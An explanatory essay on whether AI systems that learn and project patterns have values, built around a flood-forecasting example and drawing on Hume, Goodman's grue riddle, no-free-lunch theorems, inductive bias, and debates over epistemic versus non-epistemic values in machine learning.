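# Do AI systems that find and project patterns have values?

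## What is the argument that prediction commits a system to values?

A pattern detector is any system that extracts regularities from data. The simplest is a straight line fitted through points on a graph. Large language models, which extract regularities from written text, are among the most complicated. People mostly use these regularities to predict cases outside the data, such as tomorrow's weather or the next patient. In the eighteenth century David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past, and philosophers have worried ever since about how predictions can go beyond the evidence. Many philosophers of science now hold that going beyond the evidence requires value judgements. If they are right, and machines make the predictions, it can seem that the machines must have values too.

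Other people find the idea absurd. "It's just pattern recognition," the philosopher Matt Katz said of AI, as Baerren reported in *Technology could make it easier for people to attach emotions to machines*. "It doesn't feel anything." Both reactions depend on the word "values", which has several quite different meanings. A small example makes them easier to tell apart.

### A river and a warning

Suppose a town has recorded its river's level every day for thirty years and noted which days it flooded. An engineer uses these records to build a model that estimates the probability of a flood tomorrow from recent levels. The town council wrote a separate rule that sounds a siren whenever that probability is above 10%.

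The model is a predictor, meaning a pattern detector that outputs a forecast or a probability rather than an action, and the rule makes the decision. A forecast of 20% does not settle whether to wake everybody at three in the morning. To settle that, somebody has to compare a pointless evacuation with a flood that catches people in bed. O'Reilly's *The Value of Judgment*, a chapter of *Prediction Machines*, says that "Prediction machines don't provide judgment. Only humans do." It gives the example that the chance of rain is little use to people who don't know how much they like staying dry or hate carrying an umbrella.

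The council's 10% threshold contains a judgement of this kind. Let M be how bad a missed flood is, F how bad a false alarm is, and p the probability of a flood. Sounding the siren is worth it when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, so the threshold is F/(F + M). Setting it at 10% therefore means treating a missed flood as nine times as bad as a false alarm. The model, as the engineer has built it so far, contains no such ratio.

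People use "the algorithm" to mean both the learning algorithm and the trained model. The learning algorithm is the procedure that turns training data into a model. Suppose the engineer chooses the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bx + cy)), where x is today's level, y is the rise since yesterday, and a, b and c are numbers to be learned. The learning algorithm starts with arbitrary values for a, b and c and gradually adjusts them to bring the formula's forecasts for the past thirty years closer to what happened. The trained model is the formula with the final values filled in.

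The loss function is a formula that measures how close the model's forecasts are to the outcomes during training. A common one squares the difference between forecast and outcome, counting a flood as 1 and a dry day as 0. A forecast of 20% then has a loss of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 if there is a flood and 0.04 if the day is dry. The learning algorithm looks for the a, b and c with the lowest average loss over the record. The trained model doesn't use the loss function. On the night of the storm, it does a little arithmetic without computing a loss or comparing one setting of a, b and c with another.

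Developers make language models in much the same way, on a far larger scale. They first train a base model only to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next, and the loss is high when it gave a low probability to the piece that did come next. Developers then train the base model further to follow instructions and behave in ways they approve of, which produces an assistant model, the kind that answers people's questions. A base model is like a flood model for text. The comparison fits an assistant model less well, because its forecaster and warning rule are no longer separate parts.

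### The argument in five steps

Laid out in full, the argument from prediction to values runs:

1. Past data fit many continuations.
2. Choosing one of them takes standards that the data do not supply.
3. Those standards are value judgements.
4. A system that projects patterns applies the standards.
5. So the system has values.

A formula in which fast-rising water always signals danger fits the town's thirty years of water levels, but one in which it stops signalling danger tomorrow fits them equally well. Any finite body of data fits many incompatible generalisations, which philosophers call underdetermination. The engineer ruled out nearly all of these generalisations before training began by choosing a formula with two inputs and three adjustable numbers. A learner's inductive bias consists of assumptions like this one, which go beyond the data and make it prefer some generalisations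 to others.

Philosophers of science use "value" broadly. An epistemic value is a standard that people prize as a sign of truth or a means to it. The classic list is the one Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, gave in 1977: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Boge points out in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning* that it is unclear how closely these standards track truth. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is complex and narrow, but nobody takes that as a sign that its predictions are false. A non-epistemic value is a moral, social, political or practical standard, such as fairness or low cost.

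The engineer's short formula could reflect either sort of standard. Floods on this river may depend on little besides the level and the rise, or the council may have been willing to pay for only one gauge. If the standards in the third step are all epistemic, the step says only that forecasters have ideas about what makes a forecast good, which is a fairly weak claim. Its best-known defenders in the debate over machine learning make a stronger one.

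Much published work supports the early steps of the argument. Ratti argues in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction* that past and future can be alike in indefinitely many ways, so a system's builders have to make choices that narrow these down before it can infer anything. Andrews (2025) holds in *The Immortal Science of ML* that machine learning needs "conceptual or theoretical resources" to get started. This supports the need for standards but leaves open whether those standards are values.

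Others take the third step. Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result about learning without assumptions, and concludes that non-epistemic values are essential to choosing between theories. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that data underdetermine models that sort cases into two classes, such as ill and healthy, so the people who make them have to make social value judgements. Johnson gives the argument at length in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, finds parts of it hasty but agrees that non-epistemic judgements enter into machine learning. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, reports a "near consensus" among specialists that value-free science is untenable, but calls that consensus "far from complete".

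Nearly all of this argument is about the people who build AI systems. In Karaca's version, the modellers must make the value judgements. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) calls technical choices value-laden because they tend to promote characteristics that a system's builders find desirable. Sterkenburg locates the values in the choices of engineers, and sets aside "the choices of the algorithm itself (whatever that might mean)". In this usage, a thing is value-laden when somebody's value judgements have shaped it. This is also true of bridges and tax forms, so being value-laden does not imply that a system has values of its own.

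Far fewer people defend the step from there to a system with values of its own. Gordon Worley comes closest, in the essay *The Purpose of Purpose*. Worley reads the no-free-lunch theorems as showing a need for norms, treats norms as one aspect of purpose, and identifies purpose with feedback that optimises for a target. A thermostat is the textbook example of such feedback, with a sensor that reads the temperature and a controller that corrects it. A trained model of the simple kind has no such loop when it runs, but Worley answers that the feedback "happened during the training process".

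That answer is not enough to establish the fifth step. The same list of examples includes a spoon, which has a purpose because a human being, who is a feedback system, made it for one. If a flood model has a purpose in the same way, that purpose belongs to the process that produced the model. Worley is also writing about purpose, and leaves open whether purpose underlies values or values underlie purpose. Worley's book *Fundamental Uncertainty* makes the broader claim that what counts as true depends on what is useful, which in turn depends on what people care about. *The Origin of Uncertainty* puts this as "truth is grounded in care". This claim would support the third step for people, but it doesn't establish who or what does the caring when a machine makes the forecast.

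In a related essay, *Does novel understanding imply novel agency values* (2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen collects reasons to think that a mind that comes to understand something new may also gain new values. One is that the parts of a mind that rely on a piece of understanding cannot fully check it, so it may steer them in ways that are not neutral. But Benson-Tilsen deliberately uses "values" for almost any kind of control, and even then says a thermostat has them "only ambiguously and at a stretch". Neither Worley nor Benson-Tilsen sets out the five steps as a single argument.

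### Four meanings of "it has values"

The fifth step can mean at least four things, and the evidence for each is different.

- **Its design reflects someone's values.** Suppose the town's record counts a flood only when water reaches the high street, and ignores the caravan site lower down. Then a judgement about whose flood matters has shaped the model. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) argues that AI systems can carry moral values, and ties this to their ability to make decisions, which in the town would point to the siren rule more than to the model.

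- **Someone trained it towards an objective.** For the flood model the objective is a low average squared error. Boge treats the loss function as the specification of the objective that people put into a machine. It may specify that objective badly. LaCroix, in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, describes the function used in training as an approximation to what the builders want, such as correctly labelled images.

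- **Its outputs show stable preferences.** A preference is a ranking of outcomes that is read off a system's choices or guides them. The siren rule shows one, the nine-to-one ratio between missed floods and false alarms. The flood model makes no choices from which anyone could read a ranking.

- **It values something.** Philosophers disagree about what valuing takes, but most accounts require more than a preference, something like a lasting commitment to a thing as worth pursuing or protecting.

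Writers on AI often use the word "values" for several of these. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) takes human values to be psychological facts and says readers can substitute "desire" or "preference". LaCroix and Prince, in the textbook chapter *Deep Learning and Ethics* (2023), use "values" for the objectives of an AI system. Sterkenburg quotes the same textbook as calling machine learning models "deeply value-laden" because they rely on induction. Each usage is harmless in its own context, but a reader who assumes the word means the same thing in all of them may draw a conclusion that nobody argued for.

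Suppose the town council tells the engineer that missing a flood is much worse than a false alarm, and the engineer responds by multiplying the loss on flood days by ten. On days like today, the river has flooded one time in ten. With the plain squared loss, the best forecast is 10%. With the new weighting, the learning algorithm chooses the forecast p that minimises 10 × 0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × p², which is 1/1.9, or about 53%. The siren will now sound when the real chance of a flood is only a little over 1%, because the council's caution is counted twice, once in the loss function and once in the threshold.

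A local reporter writes that the flood-forecasting model has the town's values built into it, which is true, since the council's judgement shaped the design. The next paragraph says that the model is for avoiding missed floods, which fairly describes the training objective. The article then says that the model would rather raise a false alarm than miss a flood. This sounds like a preference, but the siren rule raises the alarms, and the model only gives a higher number. The article ends by saying that the model cares about keeping the town safe, though the reporter has learned nothing new about the model since the first sentence. If the engineer had divided the loss on flood days by ten, the same formula with different numbers would have given a forecast of about 1% for the same days.

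If the conclusion is only that the system's design reflects someone's values, the fourth step is unnecessary, because the engineer's judgements shaped the model. The stronger conclusion, that the system itself values something, needs the further premise that whatever applies a standard also holds it. A coin-sorting machine applies the mint's standard for diameter, but few people would say it cares whether coins meet that standard. The flood model is arguably an even weaker candidate, because the learning algorithm applied the standard and stopped when training ended. Anyone defending the stronger conclusion has to identify something that a flood model or a language model has and a coin sorter lacks.

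## Why can past data not settle a forecast by themselves?

The argument starts from the problem that past data can't show by themselves that the future will resemble the past. Suppose somebody asks the flood engineer why thirty years of records are any guide to tomorrow. Logic can't supply the answer, because the river could start to behave differently overnight without contradiction. The engineer might reply that forecasts from old records have usually come true, but that is also evidence from the past, and it only helps if what has worked so far will go on working, which is what the questioner doubts. Hume made this argument in 1739 and concluded that people expect the future to resemble the past out of habit.

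The assumption that the future will resemble the past, which Johnson calls trivially true, doesn't help much because the two can be alike in so many ways. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s how much trouble this causes.

### Goodman's emeralds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) introduces Goodman's problem with two inferences. A piece of copper that conducts electricity is evidence that all copper does, but a man in this room who is a third son is no evidence that all the men in the room are third sons. Both inferences have the same form, so their form can't explain why only the first is good.

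Goodman's own example uses a made-up colour word, *grue*, which is defined using a future moment t, say the end of 2030. An emerald is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. An emerald does not have to change colour to be grue.

Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also grue, because it is green and was examined before t. There are therefore exactly as many observations in favour of "all emeralds are grue" as of "all emeralds are green". Yet an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

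Logically, "green" is no more basic than "grue", so the date in the definition of "grue" does not make it a cheat. Goodman argued this by adding a companion word, *bleen*, for things that are blue and examined before t, or green and not examined before t. People who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would need a date to define "green", as "grue if someone examines it before t, and otherwise bleen".

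Goodman's solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so "green" is better entrenched. When two conflicting generalisations fit the evidence equally well, Goodman's rule is to choose the one with the better entrenched words.

The main criticism is that entrenchment is a fact about speakers and has nothing to do with emeralds. People who had always spoken of grue would, by the same rule, be right to expect blue emeralds in 2031. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the solution makes good projection "essentially a matter of what language we use". Goodman would not have minded this much, because he thought Hume had shown that nobody can justify induction from outside, and that the remaining job was to describe and tidy up the practice. Entrenchment is quite plausible as a description, but it gives no reason to think that the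 next emerald will be green.

The riddle applies to machines almost unchanged. One input to the engineer's formula is the rise in the water since yesterday. We could also define the "grise", which equals the rise on every day up to today and minus the rise from tomorrow on. The two are identical for the past thirty years, so the learning algorithm produces the same trained model from either. If the water comes up 40 centimetres tomorrow, the engineer will enter +40 for the rise or −40 for the grise, and the two forecasts will move in opposite directions. The engineer chose to use the rise, and nothing in the record supports that choice over the grise.

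### Four rivers with the same record

The no-free-lunch theorem in computer science is a mathematical result related to Goodman's riddle. A much smaller river model can show how it works. Suppose the river is either high or low each day, and either rising or steady, which gives four kinds of day. If each kind of day either always leads to a flood or never does, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rivers.

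The town has recorded only low, steady days, which stayed dry, and high, rising days, which flooded. These records rule out twelve of the sixteen rivers. The table lists the remaining four and shows how two forecasters score on the two kinds of day the town has never recorded. One forecaster uses only the level, and the other cautiously forecasts a flood on both kinds of day.

| The river floods | High, steady day | Low, rising day | Level forecaster: number right | Cautious forecaster: number right |
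|---|---|---|---|---|
| only when high and rising | dry | dry | 1 | 0 |
| whenever rising | dry | flood | 0 | 1 |
| whenever high | flood | dry | 2 | 1 |
| when high or rising | flood | flood | 1 | 2 |

Each forecaster averages one right out of two, because any pair of forecasts is entirely right for one of the four rivers, half right for two, and entirely wrong for one. Everybody else averages the same, including someone who tosses a coin or deliberately forecasts the opposite of what seems sensible.

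The result doesn't depend on the river example being so simple. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) works through a version in which someone guesses each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing from the previous mornings. Each rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one.

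David Wolpert, who proved the best-known versions of the theorem in the 1990s, took it to mean that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". Engineers often choose between learning algorithms by cross-validation, which means holding back part of the data, training each algorithm on the rest and keeping the one that forecasts the held-back part best. On Wolpert's reading, keeping the one that forecasts it worst is just as justified. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) applies the same reasoning to two scientists and finds "no a priori basis" for preferring one's hypothesis to the other's.

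### What is wrong with the average

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the averaging. Counting the four rivers equally assumes that each unrecorded kind of day is a fresh coin toss, whatever the record contains, so it isn't neutral. The logician George Boole noticed something similar in 1854. If each ball drawn from a bag has an even chance of being black or white, independently of the others, then a thousand black balls in a row leave the chance of black on the next draw at one half. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, so unsurprisingly no way of learning does better than another.

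Under the flood model's squared loss, a forecaster who commits to 0% or 100% has an average loss of 0.5 across the four rivers on each unrecorded kind of day, while one who always says 50% has a loss of 0.25. The forecasters no longer tie, because the theorem in its usual form counts right and wrong answers and doesn't carry over to every loss function. But the forecaster who does best, by always saying 50%, ignores the record.

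Wolpert replied that anyone who rejects the equal weights must show that the true weights favour their own algorithm, because just as many weightings favour its rivals. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this repeats the problem at a higher level, since it counts all the weightings equally. They also think the burden of proof falls on Wolpert, because he is the one claiming that all algorithms are equivalent. Their answer seems right as a matter of logic alone, and it removes the most alarming reading of the theorem.

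A weaker result holds without any averaging. For every rule that goes from data alone to a forecast, there is some possible world in which it does badly and another rule does well. In the table, if the river floods whenever it is rising, the level forecaster is always wrong and someone who goes by the rise is always right. In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed how to construct such a case for any computer program, however good, that predicts the next term of a sequence of 0s and 1s. Each term of the sequence is set to the opposite of the program's prediction, so the program is wrong every time. But a computer can generate this sequence, so some other program predicts it perfectly. Sterkenburg points out that Dotan's argument from the theorem to non-epistemic values needs only this weaker result.

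Every inference from past to future needs some assumption, but there need not be a single assumption that they all share, just as everyone has a mother but not the same mother. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take this point from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of a logical error. The engineer needs to assume something about this river, perhaps that nobody is about to build a dam upstream, and people can investigate that. Their investigation will need assumptions of its own, so Hume's problem remains, but it is now much more like the problems that engineers face.

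### Where the assumptions enter

According to *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell proved in 1980 that a learner without inductive bias cannot do better than memorisation. For example, two of the four rivers flood and two stay dry on each unrecorded kind of day, so someone who refuses to prefer any river to another has no reason to predict a flood rather than a dry day.

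In Bayesian learning, the bias is in the prior, which is the probability someone gives each possibility before looking at the data. Suppose the engineer thinks the level matters most and gives "floods whenever high" seven times the prior probability of each of the other three rivers in the table. The record fits all four equally well, so it doesn't change the seven-to-one ratio. The chance of a flood is then 8/10 on a high, steady day and 2/10 on a low, rising one. With equal priors, both would be 5/10, as with Boole's bag.

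With a strong prior, very little data can support a broad conclusion. Sterkenburg gives the example of a chemist who is confident that every crystalline substance has one characteristic form. The chemist can then infer the form of all other samples of a salt from a single one. This inference rests mostly on the chemist's confidence about crystals in general, which did not come from the sample.

Other methods start with a model class, the set of rules the learning algorithm can choose from, and pick the rule with the fewest errors on the record. The engineer's formula, p = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bx + cy)), defines such a class. Here x is +1 for a high day and −1 for a low one, y is +1 for a rising day and −1 for a steady one, and a forecast above 50% counts as "flood". The formula can match fourteen of the original sixteen rivers. The two exceptions are the river that floods only when exactly one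 of the two warning signs is present and the river that floods only when both or neither are.

All four rivers in the table are still possible, and in this case the forecast depends on the arbitrary numbers with which training starts. Suppose training starts at a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, and works out each adjustment from both recorded kinds of day together. On both, x and y are equal, so every adjustment changes b and c by the same amount and the gap between them stays at 1. The value of a stays at 0 because the two kinds of day have effects on it that cancel out. However long training runs, the forecast is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%, for a high, steady day and about 27% for a low, rising day. The data don't influence either forecast, and the two swap if training starts with b = 0 and c = 1 instead.

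### Why neural networks generalise at all

The engineer's formula is also about the smallest possible neural network. Larger networks contain many similar units, some of which feed their outputs into others, and often have more adjustable numbers than training examples. Such a network can match nearly any pattern, including pure noise, so its model class excludes very little. For a long time, researchers were puzzled that networks nevertheless forecast new cases so well.

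*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) explains this with a distinction between hard and soft biases. A hard bias excludes some rules completely, as the flood formula does, while a soft bias allows every rule but penalises some more than others. Suppose someone fits a curve w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w₁₅x¹⁵ to a handful of points that lie on a straight line. Countless wiggly curves also pass through all the points. If the loss includes a penalty on each term that grows steeply with its power of x, the straight line is the perfect fit with the lowest loss. The curve can still use the higher powers if the data really do wiggle. In Wilson's comparison on three problems, with varying amounts of data, this penalised curve did as well as or better than both a simple quadratic and an unpenalised fifteenth-power curve.

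Neural networks seem to have a soft bias of this kind even when nobody adds a penalty. The clearest evidence comes from *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, by Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025). They studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer, which allows 128 combinations of inputs. They trained networks on 64 combinations until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly. A learner that picked one of these functions at random did no better than chance on the test, just as in the table of rivers.

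The networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple. To find out why, the researchers set an untrained network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which functions came out. Simple functions, meaning those whose list of 128 answers compresses well, came up far more often than complex ones. To test whether this bias explained the good forecasts, the researchers weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider range, then trained those networks in the same way. The altered networks also fitted the training data perfectly but did significantly worse on simple targets. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

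The bias toward simple functions has to be surprisingly strong. Even the network with the weakest bias gave each of the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the probability of an average one, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions, so a network must roughly halve the probability of each function per extra bit to keep the total probability at each level of complexity from rising. Ordinary networks come close to doing this.

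Mingard and colleagues also found that small networks trained to recognise images did worse on new pictures when their starting weights were drawn from a wider range. They expect the training process to add further biases in large language models. Wilson cites evidence that larger language models have a stronger simplicity bias than smaller ones, though nobody fully understands why.

There is also a theorem connecting simplicity with good forecasts, which may look like an answer to Hume. Give every rule h a probability P(h) before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

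error on new cases ≤ error on the record + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where n is the number of recorded cases. Suppose P(h) halves with every bit it takes to write the rule down. With 11,000 days of records and δ = 0.05, a rule that takes 100 bits will have an error rate on new days at most about 6 percentage points above its error rate on the record. For a rule that takes 10,000 bits the margin is 56 points, which is close to useless.

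The theorem applies only if the recorded cases and the new ones are independent draws from the same source. A river's conditions on successive days are not independent, since one storm can last a week, and a new dam would change the source. Sterkenburg notes that people often compare this condition to Hume's principle that nature is uniform. Someone who assumes the condition holds has a good mathematical reason to prefer short rules, but the mathematics does not justify the assumption itself.

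Simplicity also depends on the language used to measure it. With "grise" as an input, the shortest formula for the flood record reverses its forecasts tomorrow. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, but with limited data that amount can change which of two rules is shorter.

A preference for simple functions is also not always a good idea. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 datasets and let a search procedure redesign the activation function, the small formula that each unit of a network applies to its input. The search found little improvement on the standard designs for classifying images. On tables of data, ordinary networks often did worse than decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and the redesigned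 networks closed the gap by learning more complex functions. Teney and colleagues suggest that small changes in a table, such as a different day of the week, can abruptly change the right answer, which seldom happens with pictures. The surviving part of the no-free-lunch theorem would lead us to expect this result.

### Forecasting and filing

Some assumption always goes beyond whatever data a learner has, even if the learner got its bias from data, as these redesigned networks did. Suppose the engineer had studied fifty other rivers and found that the level nearly always matters most. That would be an excellent reason to give the level a high prior, but it only helps if this river is like the other fifty, and the records of those rivers can't establish that on their own. The second step of the argument requires only that some such assumption remains, so it is compatible with having plenty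 of evidence for one's assumptions.

A system that only stores or summarises data needs no inductive bias. Somebody chose what to measure, but a spreadsheet can return the water level for 3 March 2009, or count the flood days in the record, without assuming anything about other days. The count becomes a forecast when someone divides it by the number of days in the record and treats the result as tomorrow's chance of a flood, which assumes that tomorrow will be a typical day.

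Even a system that stores all its past data needs a rule for applying them to new cases. Suppose the engineer replaces the formula with a program that keeps the whole record and, for each new day, finds the most similar old one and predicts the same outcome. On a low, rising day, the program may have to select between a low, steady day that stayed dry and a high, rising day that flooded. Each differs from the new day in one respect, so the engineer has to decide which difference counts for more.

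## Are the assumptions behind a forecast value judgements?

The engineer may give the river's level more weight than its rise because of a belief that this river floods mainly when it is high, or because residents find a rule about the level easier to follow. The third step of the argument from prediction to values treats all such standards as value judgements. Debate about this step usually starts from Kuhn's list of what makes a good theory.

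### Kuhn's criteria

Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, describes five criteria that scientists share for judging theories. A good theory agrees with observation (accuracy), contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories (consistency), explains more than it was designed to explain (scope), brings order to facts that would otherwise seem unconnected (simplicity), and leads to new findings (fruitfulness).

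Scientists who agree on this list can still disagree about theories, because they may interpret a criterion differently or give the criteria different weights. Copernicus's astronomy, with the Sun at the centre, took about as much calculation as Ptolemy's, with the Earth at the centre, so by that measure neither was simpler. But Copernicus's was simpler in the number of circles it needed to explain the main features of a planet's motion, which was one where Ptolemy's needed two. Kuhn concluded that the criteria work "not as rules, which determine choice, but as values, which influence it".

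*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* points out that both kinds of disagreement come up in machine learning. People who want a system that uses few resources may disagree about whether to measure running time, arithmetic operations or passes through the training data. People who want medical data to be both representative and clean may have to choose, because records from a poorly served district can have many gaps.

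Kuhn's list let people who wanted to keep politics out of scientific conclusions admit that evidence alone never settles a conclusion, while insisting that only epistemic values should help settle it. Under this "value-free ideal", a government may fund flood research because it cares about the town, but that concern must not affect what the researchers conclude. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* calls the ideal "dead and buried" in machine learning, but acknowledges that philosophers of science still argue about it.

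Some philosophers think "values" was the wrong word for scientists' criteria for choosing theories. John Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, points out that two people can hold contradictory values without either being wrong, so the word suggests that scientists are just as free to choose their criteria. Eric Winsberg, whom Sterkenburg quotes, says that reading Kuhn's criteria as values is "a source of confusion", because the debate about values in science is about a different kind of value. An engineer who prefers short formulas because they forecast better would switch to long ones if those forecast better, so the engineer does not care about shortness in the way the council cares about the town.

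Boge makes a related distinction between final and instrumental epistemic value. Something has final epistemic value if people at least sometimes prize it for more than its help in reaching another epistemic good. Boge's candidates are truth, knowledge and understanding. Simplicity, scope and accurate prediction have instrumental value because they make one of these goods more likely without guaranteeing it.

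AlphaFold2 shows how a system can predict an outcome without explaining it. Biologists want to know which forces give a protein its shape, how it folds so quickly, and how to work out the shape from the protein's chemical sequence. AlphaFold2 addresses only the last question. Its loss function mainly compares distances between atoms in the predicted and real structures, and no part of it rewards getting the mechanism right. Boge takes understanding to be the final value in this field, and AlphaFold2's builders knowingly put accurate prediction ahead of it.

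Boge is not very worried by this, because biologists gained knowledge of many structures and the model may have learned some of the physics. Two researchers gave the model single sequences, which contain none of the evolutionary information it usually relies on, together with decoy structures. Its confidence still closely followed how near each decoy was to the real shape.

Boge worries more about a case from particle physics. Physicists trained networks to reconstruct pictures of ordinary jets (sprays of particles from a collision), hoping that badly reconstructed pictures would reveal unknown physics. Early results were promising, but when another team swapped the roles of the ordinary and supposedly anomalous pictures, the method stopped finding anomalies. The anomalous pictures had generally been more complex, and a network trained on complex pictures could reconstruct simple ones too.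 The team traced the problem to the squared-error loss, which rewarded the networks for concentrating on bright pixels.

Whether a loss function serves an aim is therefore a question of fact, and people can get it wrong for years. Choosing between prediction and understanding as the aim is much more like a value judgement, since no measurement of proteins could settle it. But prediction and understanding are both epistemic goods, so this supports only the weak version of the third step, while Johnson's arguments are meant to support the strong version.

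### Johnson's two arguments

Johnson builds on the philosopher Helen Longino, whose *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* examines the use of extra criteria, such as simplicity or generality, to choose between theories when the evidence doesn't settle the choice. Longino compares Kuhn's list of such criteria with another drawn from feminist scholarship, which includes novelty, variety in the kinds of things a theory recognises, and usefulness for human needs.

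Kuhn's criterion of consistency favours theories that fit the accepted ones, while a criterion of novelty favours theories that depart from them. Suppose the accepted theories in some field have ignored women. A scientist who is content with the field will prefer new theories that are consistent with it, and one who wants to end the neglect will prefer novel ones. Longino argues that both scientists are making a political choice, even if only one of them is aware of it.

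Johnson's justification argument is that somebody has to choose which criteria to use, and if the reasons for that choice are social or political, the choice is not value-free, even if all the chosen criteria are on Kuhn's list. An engineer may choose a formula with a few adjustable numbers because it is simple, or a more flexible method because the world is varied. If asked why simplicity matters more in this case, the engineer will probably explain what the program is for. If the engineer cites another epistemic criterion instead, the same question applies to that criterion. Johnson suggests that people have to stop somewhere, and that where to stop is a practical decision that depends on non-epistemic values.

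Johnson's constitutive argument is that criteria that look epistemic, such as simplicity, can take on the values of the surrounding society. In 1992, the US drug regulator approved the sleeping drug Ambien with the same recommended dose for men and women, although the clinical trials had not accounted for average differences between their metabolisms. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should, and that many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. In Johnson's account, the original researchers preferred the simplicity of having one kind of patient, and that patient was a man because their society treated men as the standard case.

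The Ambien case is good evidence that politics can affect which simplifications look harmless, but weaker evidence that nobody can separate simplicity from politics. The dose was wrong because of how women's bodies process the drug, so a researcher who cared only about accuracy would have had a strong reason to check. Johnson could reply that researchers never have time to check every difference, and that their society influences which ones occur to them. That plausibly explains how the mistake happened, but it leaves open whether anyone had a good reason for the assumption.

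Sterkenburg uses a distinction from the philosopher Zina Ward to separate these questions. Values help cause almost everything in science, if only because somebody has to want the research, so knowing that they influenced an assumption tells us very little. Asking whether values were somebody's reason for making the assumption is more informative. Ward adds that the reason that motivates a person's choice may differ from the reason that justifies it. For example, a politician who owns a nursing home may be motivated by profit to vote for higher benefits for the elderly, but justify the vote by pointing out, correctly, that the elderly need them.

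### Dotan's argument from mathematics

One could object that Johnson's examples concern only particular societies and particular mistakes. Dotan wanted an argument that holds everywhere, so she started from the no-free-lunch theorem. She argues that if we assume nothing about the problem, we cannot use predictive accuracy to choose between hypotheses. We could use simplicity or another of Kuhn's criteria instead, but we would need a reason that does not rely on accuracy, and a purely epistemic reason of that kind is hard to find. Dotan concludes that non-epistemic values are natural candidates to supply one.

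The weak point is the condition that we assume nothing. The engineer believes, for example, that water runs downhill and that a full channel has less room for rain. She favours some formulas over others because, given these beliefs, those formulas are more likely to be accurate on this river. Sterkenburg says it isn't clear what it would mean for such local assumptions to "reduce to accuracy". He thinks the natural description is that a concern for accuracy motivates them.

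He makes the same point against Johnson. She treats every assumption used to get from data to a forecast as a kind of value, and then asks whether the epistemic values can be separated from the rest. But "this river floods mainly when it is high" is a belief about the river, and it is true or false even if someone holds it for bad reasons or because it suits them.

The regress of reasons helps Dotan and Johnson less than it seems to. If Hume was right, no assumption about the future has an ultimate justification. A moral value could not provide one either, because that would solve the problem of induction. For example, the fact that the town would be safer if the river flooded only when high is no reason to expect that it does. Sterkenburg also doubts Johnson's suggestion about where reasons stop, because it presupposes that designers must actively decide to stop there. People can stop asking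 for reasons without deciding to, as most do with the question of why water runs downhill.

Epistemic arguments that do not depend on any particular society also support some general rules of reasoning, such as the rule that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 60% chance of a flood tomorrow and a 60% chance of no flood. They should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if there is a flood, and 60p for one that pays £1 if there isn't. If they buy both, they will spend £1.20 and get back £1 whether or not there is a flood. Critics object that losing money is a practical problem rather than an epistemic one. Newer arguments appeal to inaccuracy instead of lost money, but they require a choice about how to measure inaccuracy, and some critics think this choice is practical too.

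Sterkenburg's reply seems to me to be enough against the claim that moral values must fill the gap because nothing else can.

It does not affect the argument from inductive risk, which does not depend on Hume. According to that argument, moral considerations can make it reasonable to act on one assumption rather than another when mistakes in one direction do more harm.

### How a network learned to read zip codes

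Designers of real systems rely on other considerations as well as their beliefs. Sterkenburg's main example is a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. It took in images of 16 by 16 pixels and gave each one a label from 0 to 9.

An ordinary network would have to learn separately what a pen stroke looks like in each part of the picture. LeCun's team made their network apply the same small feature detectors everywhere, because a detector useful in one place is likely to be useful in another, and a 7 is still a 7 if it moves slightly to the left. This ruled out a vast number of functions and left far fewer numbers to adjust. The team based this inductive bias on knowledge about shapes and expected it to make the network better at reading new digits.

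Other choices had more to do with convenience. The natural measure of success is the number of misread digits, but that number changes in jumps. The training method makes small adjustments and needs a loss that changes smoothly with them, so the team used squared error instead. They also had to pick the range of the starting weights and the formula inside each unit, and there was no epistemic reason to rank one option above all the others.

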